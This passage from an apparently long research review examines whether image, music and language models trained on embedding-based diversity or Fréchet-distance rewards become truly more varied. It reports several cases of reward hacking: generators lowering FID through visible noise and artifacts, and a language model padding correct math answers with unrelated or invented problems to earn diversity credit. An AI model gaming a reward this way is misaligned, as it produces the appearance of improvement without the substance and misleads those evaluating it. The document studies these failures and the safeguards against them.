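The raters had to guess which kind of variety the researchers meant, so the low figures don't mean that people are bad at noticing variety. A red apple, a red bus and a red chair, for example, are different objects but the same colour. A diversity score is ambiguous in the same way, except that the choice of encoder determines in advance which kind of variety counts, usually without the developer knowing which.

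Albuquerque and colleagues compared the diversity of five text-to-image generators on 86 pairs of concept and attribute, telling raters which attribute to judge. Five raters judged each comparison, which showed eight images from one generator next to eight from another. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and no other generator was significantly more diverse than either.

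The researchers then checked how often the Vendi Score matched the raters' judgments, using several kinds of embedding, including some from vision-language models that also took the name of the concept or attribute as input. With a suitable encoder, the score matched about 65% of the judgments, and about 80% when the two generators differed more. This may be enough to rank generators after many comparisons, but it is a weaker basis for a reward because the errors may not be random. For example, if the encoder gives too little weight to colour, training will repeatedly under-reward new colours.

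### Early ways to lower FID

Most experiments that trained image generators on a fixed encoder used the Fréchet distance, and the usual version, FID, relies on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2023) that this makes FID easy to lower by selecting generated images so that the classifier's labels occur about as often as they do among real images. For instance, a set of portraits might get a lower FID because it contained the right number of pictures that the classifier labels as neckties, even though none of the portraits was more realistic.

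Training can change the images a generator produces, whereas selection can only choose among them. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) had already made such training practical in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*. The main obstacle was speed, because the formula requires the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at every training step. Their algorithm, FastFID, gets the same result from the eigenvalues of a much smaller matrix, with one row for each image in the batch. For a batch of 128 images, this reduced the computation from about 12 seconds to 0.23 seconds.

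FID was added to the loss of three generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. FID improved for all three generators. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it fell from 21.8 to 11.5.

When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps, the generator began to produce unrealistic artifacts. Glow, a different type of generator with no discriminator, also produced artifacts. They suspect that the discriminator learns to recognize and penalize such artifacts, which FID alone doesn't do.

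Training the generator BigGAN on FID alone, without its discriminator, could still improve some images. A bird without a beak gained a beak-like feature, and a headless dog gained a head, though some versions of the dog gained two heads.

A simplified example shows why a second head might not hurt the score. Suppose one number in the embedding counted heads. Among real photographs, a fifth might show no head, three fifths one head, and a fifth two heads because they show two dogs. The mean is then 1 and the variance 0.4. A generator that drew only single dogs, with a fifth of them headless and a fifth two-headed, would match both values. The covariance between heads and eyes might not reveal the problem either, since a two-headed dog can also have four eyes.

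### How to train on FID at scale

A reliable FID requires tens of thousands of images, far more than a generator can usually process in one training step. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by separating the number of images used to estimate the distance from the number used to compute the gradient. Their method, FD-loss, works as follows:

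1. The generator produces a batch of 1,024 images, and a frozen encoder embeds them.
2. The program combines the new embeddings with information from earlier batches. It either keeps a queue of recent embeddings or maintains running averages from which it can calculate the mean and covariance.
3. It computes the Fréchet distance between these combined statistics and stored statistics of real images.
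4. The gradient passes only through the current batch. The program treats everything from earlier batches as constant.

Using only the current batch worsened the FID of pMF-B, a small generator, from 3.31 to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 embeddings lowered it to 0.89, and running averages lowered it to 0.81. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had succeeded with batches of 128, probably because their generators started from much worse scores and still had a discriminator.

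The best generators that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception-v3 reached an FID of 0.72, while 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68. Real photographs don't score zero because FID measures the distance to the training set, and two different collections of photographs rarely have identical statistics. A generator with a lower FID than the validation set matches the training set's mean and covariance more closely than those photographs do, but its images aren't necessarily more realistic.

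People still preferred real photographs to images from even the best generator. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of nine-image grids, choosing the grid with the higher visual fidelity. In all three families of generators tested, they preferred the trained version to the original, so the training did improve the images. The trained versions in this test used three encoders instead of Inception-v3 alone, and the best one had an FID of 0.77.

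### What other encoders revealed

To find out what FID missed, Yang and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance with five newer encoders: ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The raw distances differ by orders of magnitude between encoders. The researchers therefore divided each distance by the one for real validation images:

$$\text{FDr}_{\phi}=\frac{\text{FD}_{\phi}(\text{generated},\ \text{training set})}{\text{FD}_{\phi}(\text{validation set},\ \text{training set})}$$

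Here $\phi$ is the encoder. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as far from the training set as the validation images are, and a ratio of 10 means they are ten times as far. The average over all six encoders, including Inception-v3, summarizes the result. The table shows the ratios for pMF-B before and after training on different encoders.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average |
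|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception-v3 lowered the ratio measured with Inception-v3 by 76%, but the ratio measured with CLIP fell by only 10%. The generated images were then less than half as far from the training set as real validation images when measured with Inception-v3, but 21 times as far when measured with CLIP. Training on SigLIP2 more than halved the average ratio but raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71. Yang and colleagues found that FID misranked the generators, because those trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the one with the lowest FID.

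The average depends heavily on the encoders with the largest ratios. SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute two thirds of the original generator's total, so an improvement on those two can outweigh a decline on Inception-v3 or ConvNeXt, as it does in the third row.

Much of the gain from training on three encoders carried over to the three encoders held out of the loss. For the largest generator in the same family, pMF-H, the average ratio fell 86% on the trained encoders, from 7.65 to 1.09, and 56% on the held-out encoders, from 6.09 to 2.69.

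In some runs, however, scores from the held-out encoders got worse. When Yang and colleagues extended the queue to 500,000 embeddings, many of those in the queue came from outdated versions of the generator. The run looked successful by FID, which improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but the average ratio rose from 13.70 to 17.67 and CLIP's ratio rose from 23.3 to 33.9.

The same pattern appeared with JiT, a family of generators that normally refine an image in many steps. Yang and colleagues trained them to produce an image in a single step. With Inception-v3 as the only encoder used in training, the smallest model's FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its average ratio over six encoders worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The average ratio also worsened for the two larger models. This comparison is harsh because the original models ran the network up to 200 times per image and the trained ones ran it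 once. Without further training, the middle-sized model had an average ratio of 215 in a single step, so training had helped greatly on every encoder. Still, the single-step models overtook the originals on FID but not on the average ratio.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately optimized the older scores aggressively, with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Besides FID, they optimized the Inception Score, which is high when the classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images cover many classes evenly. Its maximum is 1,000, and real validation images score 232. The trained generator scored 660 with an FID of 2.09, both better than the original generator's. However, its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and its average ratio had risen to 50.66. This experiment bears more directly on diversity than the others because the Inception Score is partly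 meant to reward variety.

### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, published in August 2026, gave this failure the name "Fréchet hacking" and demonstrated it in two experiments.

Researchers froze the weights of the image generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image, solely to lower FID. The pattern was clearly visible as fine-grained artifacts, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

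This 23% improvement came without any change to the objects, poses or backgrounds in the images. Adding the same noise pattern to two images doesn't change the pixel-by-pixel difference between them, except where pixels reach the limit of black or white. Their embeddings can still move by different amounts, because the encoder is nonlinear. The noise could therefore have corrected the mean of the embeddings, their covariance or both.

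Developers are unlikely to add visible noise on purpose, so Gao and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training. They trained the smallest JiT model with FD-loss on Inception-v3 and tracked the ratio on CLIP, a second encoder not used in training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. This is a clear example, but the decline on CLIP is modest and the result covers only one generator and one held-out encoder. Because both scores come from the same run, the result avoids the problem of comparing a single-step model with a 200-step one.

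Using several fixed encoders may not make longer training safe. Gao and colleagues extended a run on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE, and its FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.71. The average ratio on the three held-out encoders hardly changed, from 8.45 to 8.63, while the published averages imply that the ratio on the three trained encoders rose from 2.61 to 6.77. Hacking would have improved the trained scores and worsened the others, so the longer run looks more like unstable training than exploitation of the encoders. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose adding an encoder that keeps learning during training.

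### Whether the Fréchet results show a loss of variety

The Fréchet distance combines quality and diversity in one score, so it rises if images are blurred or distorted, and also if they are sharp but too similar to each other. The experiments above show that a fixed encoder can fail as a training target, since a generator's score can improve while its images get worse by other standards. Most of the visible damage was to quality, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that a loss of variety could go undetected in the same way.

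Yang and colleagues also report two measures that separate these properties. Precision estimates the share of generated images that are close to some real image, and recall estimates the share of real images that are close to some generated one. Recall therefore has a similar purpose to the Image Retrieval Score. The table gives the values for the smallest JiT model, along with the average ratio.

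| Images | Precision | Recall | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Original generator | 0.81 | 0.50 | 15.65 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.76 | 0.67 | 22.48 |
| Trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 5.53 |

Training on Inception-v3 raised recall to the level of real photographs, even though the average ratio got worse. Training on three encoders gave a much better average ratio but lower recall. Judged by recall, the Inception-v3 run gained variety, although it had the clearest signs of a misleading FID. Recall also depends on embeddings, so it may share some of FID's blind spots, but there is no sign of a hidden collapse in these figures.

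However, a Fréchet target can visibly reduce variety if its reference set is narrow. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one with a reference set of 3 million realistic photographs from the web and the other with 60,000 stylized images generated by GPT-4o. In the published examples, the first version tends towards photorealism and the second towards the stylized look, whatever the prompt describes. If the reference images share a style, a generator lowers the Fréchet distance by adopting that style, so a good score reflects the narrowness of the reference set.

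### A bonus for images unlike their neighbours

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test, because developers can reward variety separately from quality. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this for text-to-image models in *GARDO*. Their main experiments used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One task rewarded images that contained the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, as measured by the GenEval test. Another rewarded correctly written text within the image.

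For each prompt, the model generates 24 images, and the encoder DINOv3 embeds them. The program finds the cosine distance $d_i$ from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group. It then adjusts the image's advantage $A_i$, which is positive if the image's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below:

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}}=\begin{cases}d_i\,A_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

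The formula multiplies the advantage by the distance instead of adding the two, so the distance can't outweigh the quality reward or turn a negative advantage into a positive one. It does this only for images with above-average rewards, so bad images aren't rewarded for being strange.

Nearest-neighbour distance also avoids a weakness of mean pairwise distance, which can be highest when a model repeats a few extreme outputs. An exact copy is at distance zero from the original, so neither receives positive credit. But this only works for copies that the encoder places close together. If a new background moves the embedding enough, the same motorcycle in the same pose could receive credit many times.

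Multiplying by the distance also shrinks positive advantages, because images for one prompt usually have a cosine distance well below 1, but it leaves negative advantages at full size. At a distance of 0.2, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.2, while an advantage of −1 stays at −1. The policy therefore learns relatively more from what to avoid than it would under ordinary GRPO.

He et al. combine the bonus with two changes to the KL penalty. They apply the penalty to only about a tenth of the images, those whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models, and they regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The table shows results for the GenEval task, where diversity is the mean pairwise distance between images for the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100.

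| Model | GenEval score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 |

The bonus increased diversity by 25%, to above the original model's level, with no loss on GenEval. Its effect was smaller on the text-writing task, where diversity rose from 19.89 to 21.60, just below the original model's 21.84. The method did much worse with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Diversity was 14.57, higher than the 11.78 from the unpenalized version of that algorithm but a third below the original model's level. There was no run without the bonus for comparison, so its own contribution in that setting is unknown.

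He and colleagues computed these diversity figures with DINOv3, the same encoder that supplied the bonus, which is a serious limitation. If the policy had found changes that moved DINOv3's embeddings without mattering to people, those changes would have counted as diversity in the evaluation too. He and colleagues did use 200 separate prompts and a different formula from the one in training, so the increase isn't just memorized from the training prompts and doesn't depend on the nearest-neighbour formula.

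The checks on quality are more independent. Adding the bonus raised the score from HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences, from 8.61 to 9.27, still below the original model's 9.70. Two other scores that played no part in the training, PickScore and ClipScore, also rose. He and colleagues list two more quality scores as unseen, but these came from the same reward models that helped decide which images to penalize. The policy doesn't seem to have obtained the bonus by making images noisy or broken, the way Gao and colleagues' noise pattern improved FID.

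In a toy experiment, He et al. trained a small network to produce points from several high-reward clusters, one of which had a tenth of the others' probability in the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty collapsed onto fewer clusters, while the diversity bonus recovered all of them, including the rare one. The formula can therefore preserve modes when the distances reflect the clusters, but the experiment doesn't test whether an image encoder provides such distances.

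### Music trained on the Vendi Score

In one experiment, *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) used the Vendi Score itself as the only reward to fine-tune a model that turns text descriptions into 32-second instrumental clips. The encoder was CLAP, which plays a role for sound similar to CLIP's role for images.

To assign credit to individual clips, the method has the model generate two batches for the same prompts. It takes the batch with the higher score, then goes through it clip by clip and swaps in the other batch's version whenever this raises the score. This produces a more diverse set and a set of leftovers. Training makes the model more likely to generate clips like those in the first set and less likely to generate clips like those in the second.

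The Vendi Score rose by 40.84%, but the music became distorted and lost aesthetic quality. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which contains no information about quality. When they alternated at random between the Vendi Score and a model of human aesthetic ratings, both scores improved.

The distortion suggests that some of the extra diversity in the first run came from damaged audio. The improved version is harder to assess because the aesthetics model also uses CLAP embeddings, so both rewards relied on the same encoder. Bai and colleagues ran a listening test, but it covered two models trained on other rewards, so listeners never judged whether the model that scored higher on diversity produced more varied music.

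Their evaluation also measured a different kind of variety from GARDO's. It used one music clip for each of 2,185 prompts, so the score could rise because clips for different prompts became easier to tell apart, even if repeated clips for the same prompt still sounded similar.

DRAGON provides stronger evidence on held-out encoders for another reward, the Fréchet audio distance, which is the audio equivalent of FID. Bai and colleagues trained one model with CLAP and another with the encoder from the music generator's own autoencoder, which compresses audio. Both used the same reference music. The table shows how often each trained model had a lower distance than the original model across 1,000 random samples of 40 clips.

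| Encoder used in training | Wins measured by the autoencoder | Wins measured by CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 70.5% | 1.0% |
| CLAP | 61.5% | 73.5% |

The model trained with the autoencoder improved on the autoencoder's score but was worse than the original in 99% of comparisons on CLAP. Training with CLAP did improve the autoencoder's score, probably because CLAP's embeddings contain more information. They have 512 dimensions and the autoencoder's have 32, so a model can match the autoencoder's means and covariances while many other properties of the music change. The loss on CLAP may have been small, since win rates measure how consistent a decline is, not its size.

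The autoencoder gave much better results when Bai and colleagues scored each song separately, by dividing it into short segments and comparing their distribution with the reference music. The model trained on this score won 93.9% of comparisons on that score and 83.9% on CLAP's version. In the listening test, 21 raters preferred its music to the original model's in 61% of comparisons. A fixed encoder can therefore be a useful target for quality, even without human ratings in training.

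Variety, as measured by the Vendi Score, fell by an average of 17.7% across all the runs that scored songs separately, compared with 3.2% for the runs that scored the whole set together. A likely reason is that when songs are scored separately, each one has to resemble the reference collection by itself, which leaves less room for songs that are unusual in different ways. The listening test couldn't have revealed this loss, because raters heard one pair of clips at a time and judged only which sounded better.

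No published experiment appears to have trained an image generator on an embedding diversity score and then had people judge the variety of its images one attribute at a time. Albuquerque and colleagues' rating procedure would suit such a test, since raters agreed closely and took an average of 32 seconds per comparison. For GARDO, raters could count the colours, poses and settings among eight images for one prompt, with and without the diversity bonus.

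## Have text models learned to earn the diversity reward without becoming more varied?

A language model did this in at least one experiment. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, DQO, rewards a model for the volume its responses span in embedding space. They found that the model learned to answer a math question correctly and then add unrelated text, which made its responses look different from each other. The padding disappeared when they graded the whole response instead of only the final answer. With that change, models trained with DQO produced more varied output than ordinary models by several measures not used in training, although most of those measures don't show what kind of variety it was.

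### How DQO combines quality and diversity

For each prompt, the policy generates $k$ responses, and DQO trains it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i)+\alpha\log\det L\Bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the quality reward, $L$ is the similarity matrix of the embeddings, $\alpha$ is the weight of diversity and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model.

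Chen and colleagues give this objective a geometric meaning. If $\alpha=\beta$, the ideal policy would choose each group of responses with a probability proportional to the squared volume spanned by the vectors

$$\psi(y)=\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}\;\phi(y)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the embedding, scaled to length 1. The embedding determines a vector's direction, and the reward helps determine its length. Good responses have long vectors, dissimilar responses have vectors at wide angles, and a group needs both to span a large volume. For two responses with a cosine similarity of $c$, the squared volume is proportional to $e^{(r_1+r_2)/\alpha}(1-c^2)$. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 must therefore earn $1.37\alpha$ more total reward than a pair with a similarity of 0.5 to be equally likely, if the reference model rates both pairs the same.

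Actual training departs from this ideal in two ways. First, a language model generates its responses independently, so it can't choose them as a group. It can only spread its distribution so that independent samples tend to differ. Second, DQO adds the identity matrix to $L$ for stability. This is equivalent to giving each response an extra component of length 1 at right angles to everything else, so two identical responses count as if they were 60 degrees apart. The diversity reward becomes much weaker as a result, and the difference in the example shrinks from $1.37\alpha$ to $0.16\alpha$.

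Chen and colleagues tested adding only a tenth of the identity matrix. The gain from replacing two identical responses with two orthogonal ones then rises from 0.29 to 1.75. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, lexical diversity surged and the quality of a single response nearly halved. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, graded every response during that run, but its penalty for bad text was too small to prevent the drop in quality.

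DQO then credits each response with its marginal contribution, which is the group's score minus the score of the group without that response. The subtraction also makes the updates less noisy, and it doesn't change the expected update because the subtracted score depends only on the other responses.

### One hundred city recommendations

Chen and colleagues illustrated the effect of the choice of formula with a simple task, recommending a city to visit and giving a reason. They trained one model on quality alone, one with mean pairwise distance as the diversity score and one with the log-determinant, then sampled 100 answers from each. The last column of the table gives the effective number, a measure from ecology, calculated from their counts.

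| Diversity reward | Recommendations | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Log-determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

With pairwise distance as the reward, two cities made up 85% of the answers. In theory, this score leads to repeating a few distant answers, and the result was close to that. The log-determinant did better, but the two most common cities still made up 67% of the answers.

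The result is useful because counting city names requires no encoder. However, it comes from a single prompt, and the two dominant cities are an odd result for a distance-based reward, since both are in the southern United States. The responses also included reasons, so differences in how the model described the cities may have kept the embeddings far apart.

### Correct answers followed by unrelated text

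The padding appeared on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for both correct final answers and embedding diversity. In their published example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones, and the model correctly answered that she has 110 coins in total. It then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a long sum of powers of five and began to solve it.

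A diversity reward can give a model more incentive to add unrelated text than to find a new solution. Suppose four correct solutions all have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and each earns a diversity credit of 0.27. If one of them adds unrelated text that lowers its similarity to the others to 0.5, its credit rises to 0.59 and its reward for correctness stays the same. Solving the problem another way might change the embedding less and could lead to a wrong answer.

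Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that text on another subject would earn less. The model then padded its answers with text on a related subject. In one case, after correctly working out how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks in a week, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved that too. A checker that accepted only responses ending in the correct answer would have rejected both examples, but the model might then have learned to put the irrelevant text first.

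They describe the behaviour through examples and don't report how often it occurred. They conclude that a reward for the final answer alone is inherently open to this exploit. For the main experiments on GSM8K, they added a reward model and report that the padding did not occur. They also list this as a limitation, because much work on reasoning relies on automatic answer checks.

### What each safeguard blocks

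Developers use several safeguards against such exploits, often together.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model grades the whole response | Irrelevant or incoherent text, unless the diversity weight is too high | Good responses that differ in unimportant ways |
| Only correct answers earn diversity credit | Unusual mistakes | Padding around a correct answer |
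| A cap or a shrinking weight on the credit | Diversity outweighing correctness | Any cheap change worth less than the cap |
| Quality multiplied by diversity | Worthless but unusual responses | Padding that the quality score ignores |
| A penalty for leaving the reference model | Text that the reference model finds very unlikely | Irrelevant text of a familiar kind |

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of restricting credit to correct answers. Its method, DIVER, measures overlap in wording and equations instead of embedding distance, but it still rewards the policy for responses that look different. When the researchers gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Restricting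 the bonus to correct responses avoided both problems.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rebellious Student*, with a method that uses no diversity score but strengthens unexpected word choices in correct solutions. Without the restriction to correct solutions, responses kept getting longer and training collapsed after about 40 steps.

This restriction alone can't explain why DIVER avoided padding, because the padded answers in the DQO experiment were correct. DIVER also caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training, which may have made padding less worthwhile. Hu and colleagues offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it relies on a result about bonuses that cancel out over a complete attempt, and theirs doesn't. By their own derivation, the diversity of the finished response remains in the total. Two correct answers can therefore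 earn different totals, so any protection against padding has to come from the practical safeguards.

Even a cap may limit the bonus's effect less than it seems to. DIVER builds on GRPO, which divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, and seven earn the same bonus while the eighth earns a larger one. The eighth then has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, whether its bonus was larger by 0.3 or by 0.003. The cap keeps wrong answers from ranking above correct ones, but among correct answers a trivial difference in bonus can affect the update as much as a large one.

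Multiplying the diversity reward by a quality score works like rewarding diversity only among correct answers, if wrong answers score zero. It has the same weakness if the quality score measures only the final answer. GARDO had an advantage because it checked its image generators against other reward models as well as scoring them on their main task.

DQO's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the padding appeared anyway. A likely reason is that the GSM8K runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model trained on large amounts of mathematical text. For such a model, another exam question is a fairly natural continuation after an answer. Hu and colleagues' main experiments didn't use the penalty.

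Wang and colleagues combine several safeguards. A program checks the final answer of each rewritten solution, and a language model then checks whether the reasoning is sound. Rewrites that pass also earn a reward for being likely under the frozen original model, given only the question. This reward is averaged over tokens, so fluent but irrelevant text might barely lower it. The reasoning check seems more likely to catch such text.

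### Evidence that DQO's extra variety is useful

With the reward model in place, DQO improved on ordinary training in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, they compared it with plain GRPO and with a version of GRPO that rewards randomness in word choice. The second column shows the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten responses.

| Training method | Unique four-word sequences | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
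|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32% | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| GRPO with word-level randomness | 38% | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO | 42% | 76.3% | 91.2% |

DQO solved about as many problems as GRPO in one attempt and left about a quarter fewer unsolved after ten. The policy couldn't have achieved this by exploiting the encoder, because the answer check uses no embeddings. It couldn't have done so by adding irrelevant text after an answer either, since that doesn't help solve another problem. At five times the diversity weight, DQO solved 77.7% of problems in one attempt and 93.3% within ten.

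The gain doesn't necessarily depend on embeddings, because the reward for randomness did slightly better than DQO at its standard weight. The randomness reward did badly on Dolly, though, scoring 4.71 for single-response quality, against 5.65 for ordinary training and 5.92 for DQO. High lexical variety also doesn't ensure that a model solves more problems. With a third method, which rewards answers to which the policy assigns low probability, 86% of four-word sequences on GSM8K were unique, but the model solved only 80.4% of problems within ten attempts.

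Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to score the diversity of the models' responses, and it rated DQO's as more diverse on all four tasks. To check these scores, they had people compare responses to 18 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie, the average human score for DQO was 0.66, and no prompt scored below 0.5. GPT-4o mini and the human raters both favoured DQO on 16 of the 18 prompts. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation between the published values is only about 0.41. GPT-4o mini therefore seems reliable for judging which model is more diverse overall, but less reliable for measuring how the size of the difference changes from prompt to prompt.

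This is some of the best available evidence that people notice the extra variety. It doesn't show what kind of variety they noticed, because they were asked only which model's responses were more diverse. Repeating the training with other encoders gave similar results, but these were all general-purpose text encoders, so they could share the same blind spots.

### Exploration rewards on harder problems

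In research on reasoning, the usual purpose of a diversity reward is exploration. A model that tries more kinds of answer should find correct ones that it would otherwise miss. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the original model as the frozen encoder. They average its internal vectors over the whole response to get an embedding $h_i$, then give each response the bonus

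$$b_i=h_i^{\top}\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}h_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the other responses in the group contain little in the direction of $h_i$.

With the same embeddings and $\lambda=1$, DQO's credit for a response equals $-\log(1-b_i)$, so this method and DQO rank the responses in the same order. In the earlier example with two identical responses and one orthogonal to them, $b_i$ is 0.5 for the unusual response and 0.33 for each duplicate, and DQO's credits are 0.69 and 0.41. The methods differ more in the encoder and the weight. Tuyls and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.01 and add it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

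They first tested the score without any training. From thousands of responses to each question, they selected those with the most varied embeddings and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen2.5-14B, this method was over 50% more efficient than random selection on several tasks, including the Game of 24. The improvement on that game is somewhat surprising, since Fang and colleagues found that whole-response embeddings barely separate its different solutions. But a weak signal can be enough when there are thousands of candidates, and avoiding repeated mistakes also helps.

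The benefit depended on the quality of the responses. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse. Selection also didn't help one 7-billion-parameter model at a high sampling temperature, probably because the encoder's embeddings make incoherent text look novel even though it is no more likely to be correct.

Tuyls and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the bonus on three sets of mathematics problems. With many attempts per problem, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved fewer problems than the original model, while the model trained with the bonus solved at least as many as the original. On the difficult AIME 2024 competition, the bonus-trained model solved as many problems within 80 attempts as the GRPO model did within 256. These results are averaged over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area.

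The quality reward was an answer check, the same kind of reward that led to padding with DQO. The much lower weight may have helped, and so may giving no bonus when every response in a group is wrong. Tuyls and colleagues found that a bonus in such groups hurt performance. This is probably due to GRPO's standardization, because the bonus would be the only difference between the responses' rewards, and the model would learn to be wrong in unusual ways.

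They also report that the trained model's responses were less likely under the original model, and interpret this as novelty. New strategies could make responses less likely, but so could odd phrasing or irrelevant additions. The greater number of solved problems is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the model used more strategies, because solutions with the same strategy but different calculations can also fail on different problems.

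The case for another embedding reward is weaker. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each response's reward by the sum of its similarities to every response in the group, including itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with a variant of it. Accuracy also improved with a second encoder and with a larger model. But almost all of the first gain comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and one more of the 40 on another competition. The model also solved one more of the 500 problems on MATH-500, and its scores on the other two benchmarks did not change.

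The paper measures accuracy in one attempt and doesn't check whether the trained model's solutions became more varied. Its main example of diverse reasoning is also doubtful, because much of the difference between the two solutions is in how they are narrated. One reads like someone thinking out loud, with corrections along the way, while the other sets out its notation and ends with a check of the result. The paper treats these as fundamentally different ways of reasoning.

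DIVER's results show why outside tests are valuable. Hu and colleagues report a lead of 6.7 percentage points, or two problems, over the next best method on AIME 2025 with 32 attempts. When Kim and colleagues tested DIVER on another model with up to 256 attempts, it still did better than GRPO, but only narrowly and mostly when the number of attempts was large. Kim and colleagues weren't entirely disinterested either, because they were comparing DIVER with their own method.

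### Two ways to earn the reward

The padded answers are a case of degenerate exploitation, where the responses differ only in ways that have no value. A policy can also earn the reward with responses that are all good and really do vary, but are still alike in the respect that matters to the user.

A quality reward can prevent the first failure but not the second, because it scores one response at a time. Suppose a model writes four competent stories about a retired person looking back on life. Scored separately, none of them would lose points for resembling the others, even with a better reward model. Only the diversity score compares the stories, and changing the characters' names and jobs may be enough to raise it.

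DQO's own stories may have had this problem. Chen and colleagues tested short stories built around given keywords, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge wrote that most of the ordinary model's stories began with an older woman pausing. DQO's stories had more varied characters, but the judge described a fairly consistent structure in which retired people reflect on their past. It wrote that the diversity was "primarily in the character names and their respective professions", but still scored DQO 0.8 and the ordinary model 0.4. This is one comment from a language model, not a count of plots, but it matches what the research on sentence encoders would predict.

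On GSM8K, the judge likewise credited DQO partly for varied phrasing, such as different ways of introducing a step. Lee and colleagues found that models trained with DQO and DIVER used fewer approaches than the base model, which suggests that models can also earn the diversity reward on math problems without varying their approaches more.

Degenerate exploitation is much easier to notice than variety on the wrong axis. A reader can spot it from a single padded answer, and automatic checks of response length or quality will often catch it. When responses vary on the wrong axis, each one looks fine on its own, and lexical diversity, the embedding score and even general human ratings of diversity can all rise. Someone who read only one of DQO's stories would have no reason to suspect that the others were also about retired people.

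## What would make a diversity target harder to satisfy emptily?

A quality reward can remove padding, but it can't stop a model from writing four good stories with the same plot. Preventing that requires either a diversity score that measures the right kind of variety or a way to keep variety without scoring it. Researchers have tried both, with mixed results.

### More than one encoder

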